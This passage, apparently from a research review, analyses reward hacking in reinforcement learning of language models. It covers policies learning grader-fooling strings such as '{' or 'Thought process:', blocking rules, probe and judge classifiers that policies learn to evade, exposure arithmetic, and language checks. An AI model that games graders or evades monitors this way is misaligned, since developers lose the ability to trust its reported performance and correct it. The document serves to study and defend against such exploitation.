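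A policy can learn to evade a filter only if it sometimes produces an exploit that passes, and a short run might never produce one. A penalty that grows with perplexity rewards every small step toward fluency, so a policy may learn to pass the filter faster than it would under simple rejection. If developers use the filter only to monitor a run and leave it out of the reward, the policy gets no direct signal from it. But if they keep changing the training settings until the flags disappear, they are still selecting for outputs that pass, though more slowly than if the filter were part of the reward.

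## Training runs with known exploits blocked by rule

The most direct way to test a filter is to repeat a training run in which the policy exploited its grader, but with a rule that gives the exploit no reward. Lyu and colleagues did this four times. The rules worked as written, but the policy exploited the grader again in all four repeats.

### How the runs worked

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open chat model. It was trained with GRPO for 300 steps on mathematics problems with integer answers. At each step it wrote 256 answers, eight to each of 32 problems. An LLM judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. A rule-based checker, which did not affect the reward, measured whether the answers were correct.

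There were two sets of problems. In eight attempts at each problem, the original policy had solved the hard ones once or twice and the easy ones five to seven times.

Because the original policy almost never wrote exploits, the researchers planted 14 known kinds, most of them from the audit by Huang and colleagues. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of these with strings such as "{", "True" or "Thought process:". Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three starting policies this way, rotating the percentages so that every string was rare in one policy and common in another. Because the judge's acceptance of a string is the same for all three policies, its effect can be separated from the effect of how often the policy writes the string.

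There were 36 main runs. Four judges graded 24 of them, covering both problem sets from all three starting policies. Three more judges graded nine runs in total, on hard problems only, and the remaining three runs used a policy with no planted exploits. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. An exploit counted as having taken hold when its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two checks in a row. This happened in 12 of the 21 hard-problem runs with planted exploits, and in none of the easy-problem or control runs.

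### Exposure and the first exploit

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, based on how often the starting policy writes an exploit and how often the judge accepts it. If a policy writes "{" in 4% of its 256 answers in a step and the judge accepts 63% of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5. In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

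Exposure identified the first exploit in all 12 exploited runs. The judge's false-positive rate identified it in only 6, so a developer who audited only the judge would have prepared for the wrong exploit in the other 6. The policy's rate of writing each exploit identified it in only 2.

Even an audit of the judge has to test exact strings, because an average over several strings can hide a high acceptance rate for one of them. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted lone symbols 8.3% of the time, averaged over several symbols. Lyu and colleagues tested the same judge on "{" alone and measured 69%.

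Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. The fitted relation was

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x,

where t is the training step, x is the exposure, and the logarithms are natural. An exposure of 6.5 corresponds to about step 41 and one of 1.92 to about step 144. Because the coefficient is close to −1, doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait, as one would expect if an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold. The exploits that took hold in the main runs had collected between 234 and 804. The level of 1.92 is therefore no safety threshold, since a longer run would give rarer exploits time to collect as many rewards.

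The prediction covers only the first exploit. In two extra runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only "{", which the judge accepted 69% of the time, and "Thought process:", which it accepted 86% of the time. The policy wrote "{" about four times as often as "Thought process:", and "{" took hold first, at step 40 in both runs. "Thought process:" took hold at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and had replaced "{" by the end of both. Once "{" fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance approaches 69%, so "Thought process:" earns more than the average.

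### Blocking one exploit at a time

For the four repeats, the researchers chose exploited runs on hard problems and wrote down their predictions before training. A rule rejected any answer that consisted mainly of the blocked exploit, and the judge graded everything else as before. These rules were close to ideal filters for known exploits, since they came from a set of detectors that agreed with human annotators on all 150 answers in a blind check and flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions.

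| Exploit blocked | Runs | First exploit to take hold with the rule in place | Highest remaining exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the judge accepted most often | 2 | The same one as without the rule | Yes, in both |
| The first to take hold, with R1-Distill-Verifier as judge | 1 | The runner-up by exposure | Yes |
| The first to take hold, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as judge | 1 | A claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer | No, it ranked third |

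Blocking the string that the judge accepted most often did not change which exploit came first, because the policy was already moving toward a different one. Blocking the exploit that had come first moved the policy to another, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. The researchers checked the policy every 10 steps, so these delays amount to one or two checks. Each delay also comes from a single pair of runs, so it could be due to chance.

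The three correct predictions were also roughly right about timing: the exploits took off at steps 60, 80 and 50, against predicted steps of 55, 61 and 66. In the fourth run, the exploit with the highest remaining exposure was a fake system notice. The judge accepted it on 30% of problems, barely more than the 26% of the starting policy's answers it accepted overall, so writing it brought little advantage. Ranking the exploits by the judge's false-positive rate alone would have given the wrong prediction in all four runs.

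The main runs suggest why one rule was not enough. In the 13 hard-problem runs where any exploit reached an exposure of 1.92, 24 exploits did, an average of just under two per run. Blocking only the most exposed one in each run would often have left another that also reached that level.

The planting limits what these runs can show about ordinary training. The policy always had 13 other exploits available, and in the main runs exploit strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Without planting, all 14 kinds together would have had an exposure below 0.03, even with a judge that accepted every one. The four repeats show that a policy moves quickly to a second exploit that it already writes, but not how long it would take to find one that it hardly ever writes. A single 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained for 300 steps is also weak evidence of how larger policies would search.

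A study with a larger policy and no planted exploits also found that new ones kept appearing. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter policy to earn points in simulated systems of regulations. They turned each successful exploit into a new rule and gave no reward to strategies that broke any of these rules. In runs of 100 rounds, the policy kept finding loopholes, partly because many of the new rules blocked the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism.

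### Why exploits took hold only on hard problems

On easy problems, exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold. The judges accepted exploits equally often on both sets, 14.7% of the time on average, so leniency can't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is how much an accepted exploit is worth under GRPO. As noted earlier, that advantage is √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones:

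- at q = 0.2, the advantage is √(5.6/1.6) = 1.87
- at q = 0.64, it is √(2.52/5.12) = 0.70

An accepted exploit therefore pushes the policy about 2.7 times as strongly on a hard problem, where it is often the only success in its group.

Rejected copies of the exploit also affect training, with an advantage of −√(7q/(8(1 − q))), which is −0.47 on hard problems and −1.25 on easy ones. If the judge accepts "{" 63% of the time, its average advantage is about +1.0 on a hard problem. On an easy problem it is about −0.02, so training does not make "{" more common there. In general, an exploit spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers.

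A filter that often rejects honest inputs could, by the same arithmetic, make exploitation more likely, although nobody has tested this. The plain perplexity filter in the RobustJudge benchmark accepted only 43% of honest inputs. A filter that strict would cut the share of accepted answers on easy problems from 64% to about 28%. If "{" always passed the filter, the average advantage of writing it would rise from about zero to +0.7, making the easy problems almost as exploitable as the hard ones.

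Here too, random misses do less harm than repeatable ones. Suppose a filter catches 90% of "{" answers in the earlier example, where the exposure was 6.5. If the misses are random, the policy is rewarded for only 6.3% of its "{" answers, well below the 20% for its answers overall, and training suppresses the exploit. If the filter instead always misses one variant that makes up a tenth of those answers, the judge still accepts that variant 63% of the time. The variant's exposure is 0.65, and the fitted relation predicts onset near step 440. These runs end before then, but many training runs are longer.

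The sets differ in where their problems came from as well as in difficulty, which weakens the comparison between them. Other parts of the training setup also affect when cheating becomes widespread. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 runs on coding problems with known loopholes and found that a policy that cheated more at the start did not always reach widespread cheating sooner. The learning rate changed the timing, and cheating spread earlier with more answers per problem or when training moved from easy problems to hard ones. By simulating different orders of the same problems, they found some that let training run almost twice as long before cheating became dominant. Exposure is thus best suited to comparing exploits within one training setup, which is how Lyu and colleagues used it.

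### A better grader

None of the six runs with xVerify-0.5B-I as judge showed any exploitation. That judge is the smaller of the two xVerify models that had resisted the exploits in the audit by Huang and colleagues. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned these verifiers on about 43,000 examples from real model responses to common benchmarks, and rewrote many of the final answers in different formats. The verifiers were more than 95% accurate on held-out responses.

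In the audit by Lyu and colleagues, xVerify accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems. A string that made up 4% of the policy's answers would so have an exposure of at most 0.04, far below 1.92. xVerify lowered the exposure of all 14 strings at once, while a blocking rule removes one exploit.

Accuracy on ordinary answers would not have identified xVerify as a safe choice. On a balanced sample of the policy's own answers, xVerify scored 98.5% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 98.7%, yet the policy exploited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in both of the two-string runs described above. The fine-tuned verifier that had failed when Huang and colleagues used it in training was also more accurate than the model it came from, at 97.9% against 93.3%. But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. The policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three hard-problem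 runs and the original model in only one.

Huang and colleagues trained a policy for 550 steps with the larger xVerify model, which rechecked only the answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at the end, with no late collapse. Neither study searched specifically for strings that fool xVerify, and all 14 planted exploits came from work on other graders. xVerify also needs a reference answer, so it can't grade open-ended writing.

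### Requiring a boxed answer

A format validator that gave no reward to responses without a boxed answer might have stopped all 14 planted exploits from the first step. None of the planted strings contains a boxed answer, and they reached the judge unchanged because it received the last 1,000 characters of any response without a box. Lyu and colleagues did not test this rule, but their data suggest that it would have rejected few correct answers. In a hand check of 200 responses, their hidden checker, which looks only at boxed answers, made five mistakes. All five were correct answers without a box, and after weighting they represent about 0.3% of responses.

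The policy could still have learned to put the exploit inside the box. The judge would have received the same string and presumably accepted it as often, so a box requirement lowers exposure only by making the exploit rarer at the start. To reach an exposure of 1.92 with a judge that accepts "{" 63% of the time, the policy would have to box it in 1.2% of its answers, or about three per step. A policy trained to box real solutions might not do that within 300 steps. In the runs by Huang and colleagues, however, the exploits did end up in the field for the extracted answer. The detectors used by Lyu and colleagues would not have flagged such a change, because they count any response with a non-empty box as an ordinary attempt, so only the hidden checker would have revealed it.

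*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested a similar requirement by repairing deliberately faulty verifiers one step at a time. The first arithmetic verifier accepted any response whose first number was right, and it passed 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer, boxed or after the words "Final answer:", reduced this to 28. A check for contradictory answers rejected none of those 28, but a stricter numerical comparison rejected them all. For calls to software tools, the largest improvement came from checking the values in the call as well as its structure, which cut the number of wrong calls accepted from 374 to 187 out of 500. In both cases, many wrong responses satisfied the rules about form but failed the checks on content.

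Ray then ran a simple search that repeatedly kept and altered the highest-scoring responses from a fixed set of templates. Against the faulty arithmetic verifier, it reached an average reward of 0.97 while only 15% of its responses were correct. Against the strict version, reward and correctness were both 0.76, but they had to match because Ray used the strict verifier itself to measure correctness in this test. The search did not train a language model and could not produce responses outside its templates. The test shows that repairing known bugs removes the known exploits, but it could not have found new ones.

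Ray also compared two existing tools on 40 correct and 60 wrong mathematical answers. One accepted 10 of the wrong answers, and a stricter one accepted none. Both accepted all 40 correct answers, so on this small sample the stricter tool was more accurate without rejecting any correct answers. Ray presents the result as a tradeoff because the stricter tool could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for the other. A third tool, which checks the structure of tool calls, rejected all 80 bad calls in its test because it could not read any of them. That test contained no correct calls, so a filter that rejected everything would have scored the same.

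### Finding exploits that nobody has listed

Developers can write a blocking rule only for an exploit they know about. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an automated detector could find new exploits in training logs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction following and health questions. The reward was an LLM judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as self-praise, particular words or a friendly closing. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In the other two, the rewarded feature was rare in the policy's normal answers, which fits the view that learning an exploit depends on exposure to it.

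Their detector is a language-model agent that receives the prompts, responses and combined scores but is not told about the bonus. It compares responses from early and late in training, guesses what changed, and measures when the change began. It found exploitation in all six runs and dated the onset to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which saw samples from one training step at a time, missed three of the six. An input filter sees even less, only a single response, and a good answer with a friendly closing looks harmless on its own. The researchers tested the detector only on runs that contained exploitation, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

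Early in training, self-praise was less common in good answers than in poor ones, so a rule against it would mostly reject poor answers. The policy took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it. Friendly closings on health questions were about equally common in both, so a rule against them would reject good answers as readily as poor ones. The policy began exploiting them at step 68, so a developer would need that rule almost from the start of training.

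## Training runs with a classifier screening the outputs

Unlike a blocking rule, a classifier screens for signs of cheating in general, so it might catch exploits nobody has listed. To test this, Wong and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks, each with a known loophole. They planted no exploits and did not prompt the model to cheat.

| Task | Intended reward | Loophole |
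|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing all tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | An answer can replace the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer | A wrong answer earns 0.5 if it agrees with the patient's own suggestion |
| Biographies | Number of facts, share of facts that are true, and writing quality | The number of facts counts double, and the policy inflates it with invented ones |

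Each setup had ten runs, each with a different random seed. A coding run counts as exploited if exploits outnumber correct answers, or if the share of correct answers falls below half its starting level. Performance was measured separately, with the loophole closed. Without a classifier, all ten coding runs were exploited.

### Simple penalties in the coding task

For the coding task, the probe was trained on general examples of deception and sycophancy, none of which came from the task. The judge, Qwen3 235B, received a description of how the tests worked that did not mention the loophole. Each flag took 3 points off an output's score, as many as the output could earn by passing the tests.

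In most runs with either classifier, the policy still exploited the loophole. During training, the policies learned to lower the classifiers' accuracy. Policies trained with the judge ended with slightly better honest performance than the starting policy, and those trained with the probe ended slightly worse. Policies trained without the loophole did far better than both.

### Simulated classifiers with random errors

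Wong and colleagues tested whether the classifiers were just too inaccurate. They simulated classifiers with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by randomly flipping some of the outputs' true labels. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors because they follow no pattern. The simulated classifiers with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat the real ones, both at preventing exploitation and at preserving performance. On test outputs collected before training, the real judge was 86% accurate and the real probe 76%.

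The incentives explain part of this. An exploit earns 3.5 points for compiling and passing, and a classifier with 90% accuracy takes back 3 points nine times out of ten:

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

By the time exploitation typically took off, about 35% of honest attempts succeeded. A tenth of honest attempts lose 3 points to a false alarm, so they earn on average

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest attempts therefore earn more reward. The table repeats the calculation for the other classifiers, using the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

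| Classifier | Accuracy | Exploits caught | Honest outputs flagged | Reward for exploiting | Reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, usual threshold | 76% | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Probe, lower threshold | 70% | 88% | 40% | 0.86 | 0.36 |

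Only the simulated classifier with 90% accuracy gave honest attempts a clearly higher reward than exploits. The judge was 86% accurate, largely because it rarely flagged honest code. It missed a third of the exploits, so exploiting earned about as much reward as honest work even before the policy had adapted.

If the classifier catches a share c of exploits and flags a share f of honest attempts, and a share s of honest attempts succeed, honest attempts pay better when

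c − f > 1 − s.

With s at 0.35, c − f has to exceed 0.65. It is 0.80 for the simulated classifier with 90% accuracy, 0.64 for the judge, 0.41 for the probe and 0.40 for the simulated classifier with 70% accuracy. The incentives at the start of training were almost the same with the probe as with the 70% classifier. They were much better with the judge, but it did no better in training than the 70% classifier, so the error rate alone can't explain the judge's failure.

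This calculation is rough, because GRPO compares answers to the same problem and the 35% is an average over many problems. On a problem that the policy never solves, s is zero, so c − f would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. However good the classifier is, a penalty of this size can't make honest failure earn more reward than exploitation on such a problem.

### Why random errors do less damage

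Random errors in the grader itself are also fairly harmless. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment they sometimes reversed the results for a whole group of answers to one problem, turning every pass into a fail and every fail into a pass. This flips the sign of each advantage A. If it happens with probability p, the average advantage is

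(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A,

which still points in the right direction as long as p is below one half.

Late in training, the policy scored 0.890 with correct results. Its score fell by less than 1 point out of 100 when p was 20% or lower, by 2 points at 30%, and by 8.4 points at 40%. These averages come from three to six runs per setting and only 90 test problems. At 20%, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

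Reversing individual answers did more harm than reversing whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the first lowered the policy's best score by 3.6 points and the second by about 1 point. Wong and colleagues flipped their labels one output at a time, so the errors of their simulated classifiers resemble the more harmful kind.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the grader had no lasting blind spot. Real judges do have blind spots, and the choice of judge can matter a lot. In the same study, the policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge in place of the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct answers, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. There was only one run per judge, and the judges differ in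 both the number and the pattern of their errors.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, separated the effect of how many errors a grader makes from the effect of their pattern. They trained two small models on arithmetic with a grader whose errors they controlled. Wrongly rejecting or accepting answers at random delayed learning but barely changed final performance. In other runs, the grader accepted any answer that contained a particular word. According to the figures in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the policy solved 85.6% of problems when trained with a correct grader, stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and dropped to 0.6% when it was "python".

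"Certainly" and "python" led to different outcomes because of how the policy used them. It could write "Certainly" at the start of an honest solution, but to use "python" it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Neither outcome was predictable from the grader's initial error rate. In another comparison, a grader that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low caused a plateau. A grader that accepted errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at the start but led to a worse policy.

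An exploit that a classifier consistently misses is a systematic error, since the filtered grader rewards it every time. Occasionally using a more reliable grader may help. When Egashira and colleagues switched to a correct grader on every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a correct grader on every second step.

### Penalizing or dropping flagged outputs

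Wong and colleagues compared three treatments in the coding task. A threshold penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every flagged output, as in the simple design. A graded penalty grows with the classifier's score, so most outputs lose some reward. Dropping removes flagged outputs from the group.

With the probe, Wong and colleagues measured the size of the penalties relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps, and found that setups with larger relative penalties had fewer exploited runs (a correlation of −0.65). Half-size penalties did not reduce exploitation at all, and neither did thresholds so strict that the probe rarely flagged anything. The result for half-size penalties is consistent with the inequality above, since halving the penalty doubles the required c − f to 1.3, which no classifier can reach. Larger penalties also went with a greater loss of reliability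 in the probe, though that correlation was weak (−0.24). Dropping flagged outputs avoided this loss completely, but some runs were still exploited because the probe had missed certain exploits from the beginning and these kept their full reward.

**With the judge**, dropping worked no better than a penalty. The judge's scores were so close together that the relative size of its penalties hardly varied, so a similar analysis wasn't possible. When Wong and colleagues pooled the judge and probe runs, stronger signals were again associated with fewer exploited runs.

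Dropping exploits from training can fail even when the classifier makes no mistakes. When Wong and colleagues dropped exploits using the true labels, four of ten runs were still exploited. The labels counted an output as an exploit only if it replaced the tests and did not solve the problem. Some outputs replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so they stayed in the group and earned full reward. Training then made replacing the tests more common, and dropping exploits did nothing to discourage it. A filter that drops outputs therefore has to catch the behaviors that lead to an exploit as well as the exploit itself.

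A graded penalty can also work well. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studied a similar coding loophole with a score based on the policy's activations. The score was derived from pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether someone took a shortcut. Outputs that scored above their group's average lost reward in proportion to the excess. Gupta and Joshi report that in Phi-4-mini, one of the two models tested, this cut the rate of exploitation from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of test problems solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. An exploitation rate of 24.9% is still far too high for a filter used on its own.

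A run can also look clean while its classifier gets worse. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, with a low threshold and a penalty, the policy never exploited the loophole. The probe flagged about 60% of outputs early on, all false alarms, and almost none by the end. After the run, the probe caught only 48% of known exploits, compared with 89% before. A developer could easily mistake the drop in flags for success, but if the policy had discovered the loophole later, the probe would have been much less likely to catch it.

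### Runs that stopped producing answers

In 12 of the 670 training runs, the policy nearly stopped giving correct answers but did not exploit the loophole either. All 12 were coding runs. Two gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, and the other ten had a classifier. The problem was most common when the probe's graded penalties had double the usual weight, affecting 40% of those runs.

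At that weight, the penalty is 6 times the probe's score. An honest but wrong program with a probe score of 0.3 would get a reward of 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3. In one failed run, the policy wrote a one-line program that did nothing useful. The probe scored it at only 0.03, so its reward would be 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. If no answer in the group is correct, GRPO reinforces the useless program over the honest attempt. Other failed runs ended in blank answers, long stretches of whitespace or garbled text.

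These outputs resemble the near-empty answers and gibberish that fool graders with no filter, but here training rewarded them because of the filter. Simple checks, such as a rule against blank answers or a perplexity gate for garbled text, might have caught some of them, but a trivial, valid program would pass both. Wong and colleagues did not combine their classifiers with such checks.

### Better judges, lower thresholds and easier problems

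More capable judges helped, although accuracy before training did not show which judges were more capable. Before training, GLM 5.1 was 85% accurate and Qwen3 235B was 86% accurate on the same test outputs, and both caught 67% of exploits. During training, GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy and allowed less exploitation. Policies trained with it solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for policies trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before scoring made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

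Switching judges partway through a run may not help much. Wong and colleagues took outputs from three runs in which Qwen3 235B had lost 43 points of accuracy and gave them to three judges not used in training. Those judges also lost 30 to 34 points. A developer who uses a second judge as an independent check could therefore miss many of the same exploits.

Wong and colleagues trained a probe on actual exploits of the loophole, taken from the outputs of three exploited runs, and it did much better than the general one. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds and the new probe, none was exploited. The probe also suppressed exploitation with new seeds, but its reliability dropped there about as much as the general probe's had. This approach requires a developer to let several runs fail first and to give up on catching exploits that nobody has seen.

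In the coding task, lowering the general probe's threshold raised the share of exploits it caught from 51% to 88%, but also raised the share of honest outputs it flagged from 10% to 40%, so c − f rose only from 0.41 to 0.48. By the arithmetic above, exploiting would still earn more reward than honest outputs at the usual penalty, but not at double the penalty.

Easier problems reduced exploitation even without a classifier. Wong and colleagues compared training sets of equal size on which the starting policy's success rate was 20%, 38% or 49%. Without a classifier, exploitation occurred in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest. It also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and final performance was 4 points higher. Continuing the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay exploitation. As with the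 blocking rules, exploits gain less under GRPO when honest answers often succeed.

Wu and Tang found the same effect in only one of their two models. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept producing honest solutions, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, went back to exploiting. They also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, lowering the limit in steps from 50 to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner exploitation took over in both models. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of problem sets because it changes the reward available from honest solutions without changing the problems.

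### Improved designs in the other two tasks

Wong and colleagues then applied these changes to medical chat and biographies. They lowered the thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. With the probe, they dropped flagged outputs instead of penalizing them. The table shows how the exploitation rate changed relative to training without a classifier.

| Task | Classifier | Simple design | Improved design |
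|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced exploitation to the level of policies trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not lower it.

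In the biography task, the judge's success required both the lower threshold and the better judge. The probe caught 68% of exploits in test outputs but only about 30% of those that appeared as exploitation began to rise rapidly. Dropping flagged outputs and using easier subjects made the probe's results slightly worse, so changes that help in one task may not help in another.

In the biography task, the improved judge prevented most of the invention but did not fully match the results of honest training. Policies trained without the loophole had 49% of their facts confirmed on average, compared with 32% under the improved judge and 11% with no classifier. The task's overall performance score, which gives equal weight to detail, correctness and quality, does not reflect this improvement. It was higher for the policies that exploited the loophole (1.46) than for those trained with the improved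 judge (1.25), so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen a policy that made up most of its facts.

These results come from one small policy, and Wong and colleagues knew the loopholes in advance. They set the final probe thresholds for both tasks using labeled examples of the exploits, which a developer facing an unknown exploit would not have.

Accuracy would have been a poor way to choose a threshold, even with labeled examples. In medical chat, the probe was 62% accurate at a strict threshold, where it caught 18% of exploits and flagged 10% of honest answers. At the threshold in the improved design, it was 61% accurate, caught 75% of exploits and flagged 48% of honest answers. Although that design discarded almost half of the honest answers, exploitation fell by 22 points and performance fell by about 1 point.

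## Language and format checks in reported training runs

Developers of reasoning models often check the language and format of outputs during training, mostly so that people can read the reasoning and programs can find the final answer. A check that works for these purposes may also block exploits, but showing that takes separate evidence.

### Rewards for staying in one language

DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For its successor, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the company added a reward based on the words in the reasoning:

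R_language = words in the target language / all words.

If 80% of the words are in the target language, the response earns 0.8 on top of its other rewards.

To measure the effect of this reward, DeepSeek trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model's language became less consistent during training without the reward but stayed consistent with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores, which DeepSeek accepted because people prefer readable output. The comparison is controlled, but it measures only readability and benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether the model learned to exploit the reward.

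*Magistral* describes a smaller reward, an extra 0.1 when the problem, reasoning and answer are all in the same language. A program removes formulas and code from each, and a fastText classifier identifies the language of the remaining text. Mistral also translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. It reports that the model then followed the user's language closely and reasoned as well as before. The mixed-language outputs from earlier runs had been coherent, so Mistral was making outputs less annoying to read rather than stopping an exploit.

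Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter rule in *Think Natively*. A response gets −1 if its tags are wrong or if a detector finds any language other than the prompt's in the reasoning or the answer. Otherwise, a wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets between 1 and 2, depending on how well its reasoning matches the model's own English reasoning on the same problem. They trained two models on mathematics problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. For comparison, they also did training runs with no language reward and others with a bonus of 0.1 copied from Mistral. The table gives averages over the five languages, and an answer in any language can count as correct.

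| Treatment of language | 1.5B model: prompt's language | 1.5B model: correct | 7B model: prompt's language | 7B model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 65.9% |
| Bonus of 0.1 | 0% | 46.8% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| −1 for any failure | 99.2% | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% |

The strict rule kept both models in the prompt's language but greatly reduced the smaller one's accuracy. When the researchers removed only the language penalty, that model's accuracy rose from 35.6% to 50.2%, and it answered every question in English. A second round of training under the strict rule recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

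### Bonuses and hard gates

A simple calculation suggests why the bonus failed in the smaller model. Suppose a policy solves a share a of problems when it answers in English and a share b when it answers in the prompt's language. English then earns 0.9a on average, while the prompt's language earns 0.9b + 0.1. English pays better when

a − b > 0.1/0.9 = 0.11.

The first and last rows of the table give a rough estimate of this gap. It is 14 points for the smaller model, where the bonus had no effect on consistency, and 9 points for the larger one, where it mostly worked. The larger model abandoned only Korean completely, and Korean also had the widest gap, at 13 points. The size of the gap only loosely matches which languages were abandoned, since the smaller model also abandoned Portuguese, where the gap was under 7 points. Mistral may have succeeded with the same bonus because its larger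 model loses less by reasoning in other languages.

When a check only adds a bonus, a response that fails it loses just that bonus, so training favors failing the check whenever doing so earns more elsewhere, including by exploiting the grader. Under Mistral's rewards, a response in the wrong language that fools the verifier earns 1.0, while a wrong answer in the right language that doesn't fool it earns 0.2. DeepSeek's language reward covers only the reasoning, so a policy could reason entirely in English, answer "{", and still receive the full language reward.

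A penalty like the one in *Think Natively* would remove the reward for wrong-language exploits. It would probably have blocked the multilingual gibberish that fooled reward models, but it would pass a Thai translation of "Thought process:". Training with such a penalty can also make rare responses common if they pass it, and an exploit could spread this way. Before training, the smaller model used the prompt's language in 6% of its responses, and in 0.25% of its responses to Korean problems. The strict rule raised the average share to 99% in a run that skipped the usual preliminary fine-tuning.

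DeepSeek did use a hard language filter when it selected reasoning examples for fine-tuning. It dropped examples with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks because they were hard to read. A policy has less opportunity to adapt to a single round of selection than to a filter that affects its reward at every step.

*DeepSeek-R1* does contain evidence of exploitation, but in a different part of the training. In one run, the score from a reward model for helpfulness kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. This drop is separate from the slight loss in coding caused by the language reward. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the language reward was active in that run, and it shows no matching run without that reward. It protected against exploitation mainly by limiting its use of reward models. It graded reasoning tasks by rule and used preference-based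 rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

Neither these three reports nor the controlled training runs described above compare exploitation with and without a language check, so they provide no controlled evidence that language filters reduce exploitation.

### Where language identification goes wrong

A language filter also depends on its classifier, and classifiers that do well on ordinary sentences can do badly on the text a policy produces. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that identify the language of each word in a mixed-language sentence. One of them, MaskLID, finds the main language of a sentence, removes words that seem to belong to it, and classifies the rest. The table compares accuracy on words in mixed sentences with accuracy on whole single-language sentences. The average covers 11 language pairs.

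| Tool | Single-language sentences | Words in mixed sentences, average | Spanish–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskLID | – | 33.6% | 22.9% | 37.5% |
| CLD3 | 97.4% | 54.6% | 48.2% | 86.2% |
| Polyglot Tagger | 99.5% | 71.6% | 74.6% | 94.7% |
| MixLID | 99.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 97.0% |

CLD3 and Polyglot Tagger are nearly perfect on single-language sentences but mislabel many words in mixed ones. They do much better when the two languages use different scripts. A word count like DeepSeek's is therefore easier to trust for English and Chinese than for English and Spanish.

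MixLID, the researchers' own model, does best because they trained it on mixed text as well as single-language text. When trained on single-language text alone, it labeled only 54% of the words correctly. Its training data included the corpus behind this test, which may have inflated its score, but it also led on a second benchmark, with 94.5% against 85.6% for Polyglot Tagger.

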